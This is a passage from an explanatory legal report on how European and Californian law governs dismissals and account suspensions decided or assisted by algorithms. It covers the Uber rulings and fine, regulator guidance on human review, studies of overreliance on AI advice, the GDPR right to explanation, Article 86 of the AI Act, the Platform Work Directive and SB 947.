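In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling in the cases of two drivers, and that it owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union, is partisan but quotes the judge at length. Uber had supplied more detail about its human review, which the Court of Appeal had already discounted, but nothing about the profiling or the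 factors behind the flag. It again argued that the decisions had not been automated. The judge refused to cap the penalties and wrote that Uber might be withholding information on purpose to protect its business model.

A separate complaint from France led to a much larger sum. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The CNIL passed the case to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which oversees companies whose European base is in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making unlawful automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that only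 Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

The regulator distinguished between kinds of deactivation. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking needless detours or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. For low customer ratings, they suspended some drivers and permanently removed others. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention" in these cases. The fraud finding covers only temporary suspensions, so it is narrower than the drivers' win in 2023, which concerned accounts that Uber had permanently closed after a review it could not substantiate. It still matters to ordinary employers, many of whom suspend people while they investigate. The regulator treated the suspension as a decision in itself because the drivers lost their income while it lasted, so an office worker suspended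 on full pay would have a weaker case.

Uber disputes the finding and has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivation, and that its policies include human review and a way for drivers to object. It also called the fine disproportionate, arguing that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) instead reported Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by automated means alone, which would leave open whether it did so before. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* recorded that Uber had stopped the violations and that no court had yet given a final ruling on the fine.

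WIE International, a foundation that represents drivers, has begun a class action alleging that Uber also breaches Article 22 by setting pay and allocating rides automatically. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions for lawful processing, according to PPC Land. Under the proposal, a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

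### What a reviewer must be able to do

Court rulings show employers which reviews failed, but the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to describe one that would succeed. It published a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), for consultation in March 2025 and final guidance that July, both under the same four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The regulator says the document is not a checklist, because the answer depends on the circumstances of each case, but the draft is concrete about what tends to go wrong.

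A reviewer needs access to everything relevant, including facts the software didn't have. In one of the regulator's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. If the reviewer isn't free to consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated. Reviewers also need a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. If one person can't know both the work and the software, the regulator suggests using a team.

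Reviewers also need time. The draft sets no minimum, but it warns against daily quotas and cites research on social media moderators who had a few seconds for each post. Reviewers also need real authority to overrule the system. In another example, a monitoring system emails a manager about an underperforming employee. The manager sees that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has shown them how to correct the record. A manager who risks punishment every time they wrongly overrule the software also lacks real authority, whatever the job description allows.

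The regulator's draft pays unusual attention to how the output appears on screen. A fraud score in red suggests guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and a label such as "potential fraudster" anchors later judgements, which rarely move far from it. A score of 0.5 means nothing to a reviewer who does not know what it is based on or how other people scored. The draft suggests mixing in randomly chosen people whom the software did not flag, so that reviewers cannot assume that everyone in the queue is suspect. It also suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the output, then comparing their decisions with it.

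The clerk's manager at the call centre would probably have the authority to reject the flag and might have the time. The review's weak points are that the manager saw the 86 first and was given a two-page summary instead of the file.

### How reviewers treat advice

Whether human review works depends on how people behave when a machine has already given an answer. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, although lawmakers have mostly assumed that reviewers will catch the machine's mistakes. Green also worries that a human reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and gives its makers somebody to blame. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their kind of oversight works before they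 rely on it.

In Polish job centres, software sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, and staff could change the result. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. That rate alone doesn't prove that staff deferred too much, because the software might usually have been right. But the reasons reported at the time were lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective, none of which has to do with the software's accuracy.

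Experiments can show whether people are right to agree with a system, because the researchers know the correct answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants accused of various crimes, with support from what they believed was an AI system. Incorrect support made their judgments less accurate, especially when they saw it before forming their own view. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the clerk's hearing in one respect, because the participants were judging guilt. Its results support the Dutch regulator's advice to have reviewers decide before they see the system's output.

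The strongest workplace evidence comes from a hiring study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). It gave 528 people pairs of equally qualified candidates for a range of jobs, with recommendations from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured a particular race. People chose candidates of each race at equal rates without a biased recommendation, but followed a biased system's preference up to 90% of the time in the most severe cases. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed them. A manager's sincere statement that "I didn't pay much attention to the score" is therefore weak evidence that the score had no influence.

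Reviewers don't always defer to an AI system. In the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who disagreed with a fairly accurate system usually kept their own answer. The Dutch regulator also warns of this tendency, which researchers call algorithmic aversion. People seem to rely on a system too much in some settings and too little in others, so an employer can't tell from general research how its own managers behave. It would have to test them, perhaps by adding files with a known correct answer to the cases they review.

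Showing reviewers why a system reached its conclusion may not improve their decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with people who judged the tone of reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

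In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) varied how hard it was to solve a maze and how hard it was to check the route an AI system proposed. Explanations reduced blind agreement when they made checking the route much easier than solving the maze unaided. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so an explanation that takes as much work to verify as the original problem will mostly serve as reassurance.

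Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to that of the manager with the summary. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered questions with help from a language model's replies. Explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on incorrect answers when the reply came with sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A summary that links each statement to a refund record would therefore be safer than a fluent one without links, if the manager follows some of the links.

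In *Bias in the Loop*, a 2025 experiment with 2,784 participants, Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept wrong AI suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each suggestion they rejected. Many employers also make disagreeing more work than agreeing, because they require managers to give written reasons for overriding a flag but not for confirming it.

The participants were mostly online volunteers with little at stake. A manager about to fire someone may take more care, or may be rushing to clear dozens of other flags.

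### Three managers

Suppose the call centre is in Utrecht, so the GDPR applies, and three managers each receive the file of a clerk who scored 86.

Suppose a manager opens a queue of flagged clerks, sees a score of 86 in red beside a name and clicks "approve". The company sends a dismissal letter that night. This is a solely automated decision, regardless of the manager's seniority or what company policy calls the click. It is lawful only if one of the exceptions to the ban on such decisions applies. The company would struggle to show that automating the decision was necessary for the employment contract, since the manager could have read the file. Even if an exception applied, the company would still owe the clerk information about the logic of the score, a human who can reconsider the decision, and a chance to contest it.

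The second manager reads the two-page summary, thinks about it for half an hour and dismisses the clerk. The manager has plainly exercised some judgement, and the company will cite the half hour as evidence of that. But the manager never opened the file, and so lacked the relevant information under the Dutch regulator's criteria. Under *SCHUFA*, the clerk could argue that the manager drew strongly on the score, particularly if the company's managers almost never reject one. The clerk has the better argument, though none of the Amsterdam rulings concerned a summary written by a language model.

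If the second manager had called the clerk in and asked about the refunds, the company could cite the driver who lost in 2023 because Uber had held an interview. The comparison would be fair if the manager could act on the clerk's answer. If the clerk said "that card belongs to the hotel" and the manager then checked the records, the manager would no longer be relying on the summary. But if the manager only nodded, reread the two pages and signed the letter, the clerk would have had no more influence on the decision than the three drivers had.

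The third manager sets the summary aside, reads the 41 refund records and the call notes, phones the hotel chain and asks the clerk about anything still unclear. If this manager still dismisses the clerk, Article 22 almost certainly doesn't apply. On the Amsterdam reading, the clerk then also loses the right to learn the logic behind the 86, even though the 86 is the only reason anyone opened the file.

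The clerk therefore has the weakest claim to an explanation of the software when the manager is most careful. This makes some sense, because the clerk's job no longer depends on whether 86 was a sound score. The clerk has to rely on the law of dismissal for the evidence and reasons they need. But the third manager also saw the 86 first, and it may affect how they read the late-night refunds. The company could reduce that risk by giving the records to a manager who has not seen the score and asking whether anything in them needs explaining.

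## How detailed an explanation European law requires

Suppose the clerk in Utrecht was dismissed by the first of the three managers, who clicked "approve" beside a red 86. That dismissal was solely automated, so the GDPR gives the clerk a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When the GDPR took effect in 2018, it was unclear whether a company could meet this requirement with a general description of its software, or had to explain the individual result or even disclose the formula. Courts have since answered much of this, mostly in cases about credit scores.

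### What the phrase covers

The phrase appears in three articles. Article 13 requires an organisation to provide the information without being asked when it collects data from the person, and Article 14 requires the same when the data come from anywhere else. Article 15 requires the organisation to provide it when the person asks. All three also cover the significance of the automated decision and its likely consequences. A score that the call centre calculates falls under Article 14, because the clerk did not supply it.

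None of the three articles uses the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, which guides judges but is not binding by itself. Some scholars therefore concluded that people had only a limited right to learn how a system works in general. They added that legislators had dropped a right to an explanation of specific decisions that was in an earlier draft. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, disagreed. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 create a right to explanation, whatever it is called, and that the information must at least let people use their other rights. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) also preferred the wider reading, but argued that both sides were neglecting the GDPR's general requirement of accountability.

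The dispute mattered to the clerk because, on the narrow reading, the call centre could post a notice saying that its software compares refund patterns, and owe the clerk nothing more.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled how detailed an explanation must be in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be trusted to pay. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told her nothing about its method except that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

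CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since losing. She sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to help decide exactly what the agency had to hand over. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

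The information that CK had received showed very good credit, yet the phone company had been told that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna judges therefore had reason to want an explanation that could be checked, and they asked the EU Court of Justice how detailed the law required it to be.

The Court found that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the automated process works and of its result in their case. The organisation must explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The judges reasoned that the explanation is meant to help people use their rights to give their view on a solely automated decision and to contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

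That purpose also explains why a formula is not enough. According to the Court, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible. A company can't avoid explaining its system by saying it is too complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also understand how it used them. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

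The Court did not adopt the expert's list, and it left the Vienna court to work out the details. It also did not say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. She could check her own data through the ordinary right of access, and if the agency had sent the phone company a different profile from the one it showed her, she could demand the real one and an explanation of the difference. But CK knew something was wrong only because the agency's information contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her a false explanation that agreed with the refusal, she would have had no reason to suspect it.

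### When a company pleads trade secrecy

Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a national legislature cannot decide in advance how to resolve every conflict between secrecy and access. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, protecting secrets should not leave the person with no information at all.

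The company therefore no longer decides whether its own claim to secrecy is valid. The call centre's vendor may insist that its weighting of the refund factors is confidential. The call centre would then have to submit the disputed material and let the Dutch authority decide, so it needs a contract that lets it obtain that material from the vendor. The software also compares the clerk with colleagues, whose refund figures are their personal data. The authority could plausibly withhold those figures, or release them without names, and still let the clerk see everything about the 41 refunds to one card.

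### What national courts have done with the ruling

A German court soon applied the suggestion about different data. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied to several banks for loans of about €3,000, and all of them refused her. The regional court, LG Bayreuth, ordered the credit agency to disclose each score it had sent to the banks, the data behind it, and, for every item of data, what the score would have been without that item.

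The judge saw that this method could mislead. If a person has several similar entries, removing any one may leave the score unchanged, so each would look harmless. The agency must therefore remove such entries together and report the combined effect. This matters for the clerk because the software probably rates forty refunds to one card as suspicious as forty-one.

The Bayreuth court rejected the agency's claim of trade secrecy, reasoning that nobody could rebuild the scoring system from answers like these. It thought the agency's market position depended less on its program than on the many businesses that regularly send it data. It also awarded the woman €3,000 for the feeling of powerlessness, although it accepted that she would probably have got no better result if the agency had followed the law.

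The other important German ruling came when OQ's claim, which had produced the *SCHUFA* judgment, returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court decided it on 19 November 2025. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* (2025), she had applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the bank treated as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA's records showed no missed payments. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse considered SCHUFA's general outline of its method a sufficient explanation.

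The court disagreed and ordered the authority to act against SCHUFA, but let the authority choose the measure. SCHUFA must identify the data it actually used, rank them by their influence on the score, explain how changes in the data would alter the score, and explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk. It does not have to reveal its formula or its comparison groups. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), which summarises the court's press release, stresses that abstract or general information is not enough. SCHUFA had by then announced a new score built from twelve published criteria, and the judges saw no good reason to keep the old one secret. They allowed an appeal.

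The Wiesbaden ruling requires SCHUFA to go beyond listing influences and explain why the data it used help to predict whether someone will repay. This partly fills the gap that Selbst and Barocas identified between knowing a rule and knowing whether it makes sense. A call centre under the same duty would have to explain why it thinks late refunds are related to theft.

These rulings help only people who can first show that there was an automated decision, and courts differ on how much proof they require. The Bayreuth judge presumed that banks rely on scores they pay for, and left the agency to prove otherwise. Another Bavarian court, in a judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the state's legal database, refused the claimant any information about the logic because it found no solely automated decision. It also accepted that trade secrecy protected the algorithm, which is hard to reconcile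 with *Dun & Bradstreet* unless the judges had weighed the secrecy claim themselves. In another judgment in the database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), the court required the claimant to prove, not just suspect, that specific refusals rested mainly on the score.

Austria's courts have taken the stricter line. In September 2025 the country's data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The decision, which the privacy organisation noyb (2025) has published, also found that the agency had failed to explain the logic of its scoring. But on 11 June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up. The judges agreed with the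 agency's lawyers that a score's possible influence on a decision is not enough. The lower court had to establish that somebody had made a particular decision about the man and how it had affected him.

A dismissed clerk would easily meet that requirement, since the dismissal letter is a particular decision with obvious effects. The clerk would still have to show how far the manager relied on the score of 86. The employer is best placed to know this, and the Amsterdam appeal judges held it against Uber that it could not describe what its reviewers had contributed. If the manager did more than click to approve the system's output, the clerk would need a different law, such as Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

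### The Dutch regulator's draft

Credit agencies send out millions of scores and can build a system for explaining them, but an employer with a few flagged clerks needs to know what to put in a letter. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions and invited comments until 26 May. The draft covers only decisions that are fully automated and have serious effects.

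The regulator distinguishes two explanations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Organisations must always provide a general explanation, even if nobody requests it, usually before any decision and for example in a privacy statement. It covers the categories of data that the system may use and how heavily the factors weigh overall. Anyone subject to a decision can then ask for a specific explanation, which must contain the personal data that counted in their case, the essential elements of the algorithm, and the connection between the data and the result. The essential elements include the weight of each factor in that decision and any intermediate results, such as a score or a risk category.

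The organisation has one month to provide the specific explanation, according to PPC Land (2026). It may take two more months if the case is complex, but it must say so within the first month. The regulator also wants people to know about their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that it published that April, nearly two in five didn't know they could ask for a human to intervene.

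The regulator also recommends naming the most important factor in ordinary words, and gives "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" as an example of what not to write. Following an Amsterdam court, it tells organisations to avoid "may", "could" and "possibly". It suggests a short first layer with the decision, the main data and the person's rights, and a second layer with the details.

An explanation of what would have changed the result can reveal more than the organisation expected. The regulator describes a man in Finland who asked why a lender had automatically rejected him. He learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. A list of the data categories would have mentioned sex and language without showing that a change in either would have got him the loan.

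The draft is stricter about systems that nobody can explain. The regulator considers small sets of rules and small decision trees easy to explain, and thinks extra techniques can make some larger models partly transparent. It does not think any current technique is good enough for opaque models such as large neural networks. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) infers that organisations using such models are unlikely to meet their duties. A company also cannot solve this problem by asking a language model to explain its own output. If a model says the square root of nine is three because three times three is nine, it has supported the answer without describing how it reached it.

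Taken literally, this would stop employers from using large neural networks for solely automated dismissals, however accurate the networks were. Employers could still use one to choose which files a manager should open.

The regulator follows the EU Court of Justice on secrecy and extends the principle to fraud. A company may limit an explanation to stop people manipulating the system, but only if the risk is concrete, and it may never refuse to explain altogether. It must tell the person that it has left something out and why.

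The draft is not binding, and the regulator may change it. In CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the programme note for a workshop at a May 2026 privacy conference, the regulator said it would publish the guidance later that year.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions, as part of a package of amendments to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. The duty to provide meaningful information depends on Article 22, because Articles 13 to 15 refer to it to define which decisions they cover. If the proposal passed and that reference survived, more employers could lawfully automate a dismissal, but they would presumably still have to explain it. The clerk could no longer argue that the company should never have automated the decision, which is a stronger argument than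 a complaint about a poor explanation.

The proposed changes are not imminent. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote in a December newsletter that the proposal goes well beyond technical adjustments and that it expected the Council and Parliament to negotiate for at least two to three years. The Dutch government has objected that some of the changes threaten core principles of data protection. In spring 2026, PPC Land still described the negotiations as contested.

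### The clerk's letter

Under the law as it stands, a call centre that took these rulings and the Dutch draft seriously might answer the clerk's request like this:

> On 3 March our fraud software gave you a score of 86 out of 100. We dismiss clerks who score above 80 if a manager approves. A manager approved your dismissal the same day without opening your refund records, so the software in effect made the decision. It compared the card, time and amount of each refund you issued in the previous six months with the refunds of other clerks in Utrecht. It did not use your age, your sex, your sick leave or your earlier warning for lateness. Your score was high mainly because you sent 41 refunds to one card. We enclose the dates, the amounts and the last four digits of the card. If those refunds had gone to different cards, you would have scored 68 and we would not have dismissed you. Two other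 factors mattered less. Without the number of refunds you issued after ten at night, you would have scored 81, and without your high average amount, 83. The software counts these things because clerks who stole refunds in the past often sent many to one card, late in the evening and for large sums. We have not sent you your colleagues' figures, which are their personal data. We have given them to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which can decide whether you should see them. You can ask a manager to reconsider the decision, give us your side of the story and contest the dismissal. You can also complain to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens or go to court.

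Few companies would want to send the first paragraph, because it comes close to admitting an unlawful decision. But *Dun & Bradstreet* requires them to explain the procedure they actually applied, and it would be false to describe a careful review that never took place. The third paragraph ranks the factors, as the Wiesbaden court required, and treats the 41 refunds as a group, as the Bayreuth court did. It is also the useful part, because it lets the clerk recognise the card as the hotel chain's.

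The letter contains no evidence of theft and no justification for dismissing the clerk instead of giving a final warning. The GDPR rulings concern how the system used the data, so the clerk has to rely on employment law to get the evidence and the justification.

It also leaves out how many clerks with a score of 86 turn out to be thieves. The woman in Bayreuth asked for a similar account of how much her scores really showed, and the judge refused. According to the judgment, a probability is a probability, and the banks had to decide how much weight to give it. That reasoning works less well at the call centre, where the company that calculates the score also acts on it and ought to know how often it is wrong.

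The clerk also faces CK's problem. The clerk can compare the enclosed list with the refund records, but cannot check that the score would really have been 68. The data protection authority could check, because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs from the company and from a vendor that processes data for the company. But a clerk with no sign that anything was wrong would have little reason to ask the authority to do so.

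Finally, the letter comes after the clerk has lost the job, and the company has a month, possibly three, to send it. The general explanation would have come earlier, perhaps in the privacy notice for new staff, but it could not have mentioned the 41 refunds because they had not happened yet.

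## Laws on decisions that AI only helped to make

The clerk in Utrecht could demand that letter only because the manager did nothing but click. Suppose instead that the manager sees the score of 86, reads the two-page summary, looks up a few of the 41 refunds, hears the clerk's answer and then dismisses the clerk, mainly because of the score. A person made this decision, though with a lot of help from software, so on the Amsterdam judges' reading the GDPR gives the clerk no right to learn how that software worked.

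Legislators in the EU and California have since written laws that cover decisions AI only helped to make. Britain rewrote its data law in 2025 but kept the old distinction between these and fully automated decisions, so a British clerk gains little from it.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI systems. Most of its duties concern systems that it classes as high-risk, and its Annex III lists many of these by purpose. The employment entry covers systems intended for decisions on promoting or dismissing workers, and for monitoring and evaluating their performance and behaviour. A system that scores clerks for fraud risk fits that entry easily. A general chatbot into which a manager pastes a worker's file is a harder case, because its maker may not have intended it for that use.

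The current wording of *Article 86*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer (the organisation that uses the AI system). The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not use the word "solely" and sets no minimum for how much the output must have counted.

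The manager who dismissed the clerk mainly because of the score of 86 plainly decided on the basis of that score. If the manager had put the score aside and checked every refund record, the company could argue that the decision was based on the records. The clerk would answer that nobody would have opened the file without the flag. The wording allows both arguments.

The deployer must explain what part the system played in the process and the "main elements" of the deployer's decision, which for a dismissal should include the grounds. For the clerk, a truthful answer might be that the software flagged them at 86, that the manager read a machine-written summary before the hearing, and that the manager inferred theft from the 41 refunds to one card and did not believe the clerk's account of them. This is nearer to what an accused person needs than the GDPR letter, which contained no evidence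 of theft.

The article does not mention factor weights, or what would have lowered the score. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues for a fuller explanation. It would cover the system's purpose, the specific data used, and how the deployer used them to reach the outcome, so that people can recognise a violation of their rights and react. This is a campaigner's reading, but the EU Court of Justice reasoned in much the same way in *Dun & Bradstreet*, where it based what people must be told on what they need to contest a decision. It could do so again here.

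Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also notes that the GDPR separately requires some explanation of solely automated decisions. A clerk whose manager dismissed them with one click would therefore rely on the GDPR, and Article 86 matters most for a clerk whose manager did some of the deciding.

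**When it applies.** Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, though commentary on the AI Act can easily give the impression that nothing about employment takes effect until December 2027. That is because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed parts of the Act. For systems listed in Annex III, it moved Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the duties of the companies that make and use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date stayed at 2 August 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* likewise concludes that obligations outside the amendments kept their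 dates.

An employer can still resist a request made now, for example by arguing that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet, because Article 6, which classifies those systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. This would leave Article 86 without effect for sixteen months, even though the legislators could have postponed that article explicitly and did not.

The other argument is stronger. The Omnibus rewrote Article 111(2), which now applies "this Regulation" to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. An employer that uses a system counts as an operator. If "this Regulation" means the whole Act, a call centre that installed its fraud software in 2025 would owe no explanation under Article 86 until a redesign after 2 December 2027, which might never come. SRD Rechtsanwälte's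 *Digital Omnibus AI* describes a narrower exemption, from the high-risk obligations, in which case Article 86 might still apply. A court will have to decide which reading is correct. Under the Omnibus, public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The postponement also weakens the right for anyone who does have it. The employer's duty to tell workers that it uses a high-risk system is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so until December 2027 the clerk may not know to ask for an explanation. The software maker's duty to give its customers usable information about the system is in Section 2, which is also postponed, so for now the call centre owes the clerk an answer but the Act does not require the maker to help. *We Need Explanation Cards* proposes that makers supply a card stating what an explanation does and does not support, which the deployer could use to prepare its answer.

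Article 86 sets no deadline or form for the explanation, and it gives the clerk no right to have the decision reconsidered or to get the job back. If the employer refuses to explain, the clerk can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems, and member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act. Whether the clerk can also sue for the explanation or for damages depends largely on national law. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion on the Austrian social ministry's website, has a chapter on enforcement, including claims under private law.

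### The Platform Work Directive

EU law goes much further for people who work through apps. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work by individuals at customers' request, at least partly online, and that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). The directive's rules on automated management protect the self-employed as well as employees, whereas self-employed status keeps many British drivers out of the employment tribunal. An ordinary call centre is not a platform, so the clerk would be covered only if they answered refund calls through an app that assigned the work.

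The directive settles the dispute that occupied the Amsterdam courts by defining automated decision-making systems to include those used to "take or support" decisions that significantly affect people, such as suspending or closing an account. A driver would therefore be owed an explanation whether or not a court accepted what Uber said about its two reviewers in Kraków.

The platform must tell people by their first working day which decisions its systems take or support, what data and main parameters the systems use, how much each parameter matters, and the grounds on which it closes accounts. Any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account must be made by a human. Unlike the GDPR's ban on automated decisions, this rule has no exceptions for contract or consent. It also covers temporary suspensions, which were central to the Dutch regulator's fraud finding against Uber.

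The platform must also give the person written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. It has to offer a contact person with the training and authority to discuss "the facts, circumstances and reasons having led to the decision". That wording suggests the person is owed the evidence and the justification, while the earlier notice about parameters gives part of a model explanation. A driver accused of faking trips should therefore learn which trips, and why the platform thinks they were fake. A platform that wrote only "irregular activity" would be naming its conclusion without giving the facts.

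The worker can then request a review, and the platform must give a precise written reply, with supporting reasons, within two weeks. The GDPR allows a month, which a company can extend to three. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it cannot, pay compensation. The deadline for correction is oddly drafted, because the two weeks run from the adoption of the decision and not from the worker's request. On a literal reading, a driver who requests a review on the tenth day after the decision may get a reply on the twenty-fourth, ten days after the correction deadline.

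The directive also requires that the people who oversee automated decisions have authority to override them, and it forbids the platform to dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. This addresses the Dutch regulator's concern that managers may be punished for overruling software.

The remedies are also stronger than those in the AI Act. Workers must still have access to impartial dispute resolution and compensation after their contract ends. Courts must be able to order the platform to disclose evidence it controls, including confidential evidence if there are measures to protect it. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum for breaches of the rules on automated management. The right to reasons and review does not extend to people who count as business users under a separate EU regulation on online marketplaces, which has its own rules on giving reasons.

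A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and the deadline for passing them was 2 December 2026. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had adopted the required laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The day after it, Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported in EUobserver that four had. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) groups with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, on the Hungarian news site 444. On deadline day the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

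The delay matters because a worker generally cannot sue a private company on a directive that the government has not yet put into national law. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, which helps a little. A courier in Milan can now rely on these rights, while one in Amsterdam mostly has to wait. Stawiska adds that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour law. The directive forbids governments from using it to justify lowering protection, but someone would also have to enforce that ban.

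### California's SB 947

In most of the United States, a private employer could dismiss the clerk without mentioning the 86. That will change in California on 1 July 2027 under SB 947, which became law on 30 September 2026. The office of the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, called it the first of its kind in the country in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

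SB 947 was the California legislature's second attempt. In 2025 both houses passed SB 7, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). A 2025 California Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 7 that required employers to notify workers before using automated systems for most employment decisions, and barred employers from relying primarily on a system when disciplining or dismissing anyone. Newsom objected that the advance notice was overly burdensome, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* (2026). McNerney dropped the notice requirement from SB 947.

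The statute, which appears in CalMatters' bill database as *SB 947* (2026), covers systems that issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement. The fraud score clearly qualifies, and the language model's summary may. The law applies to private and public employers, including cities and school districts.

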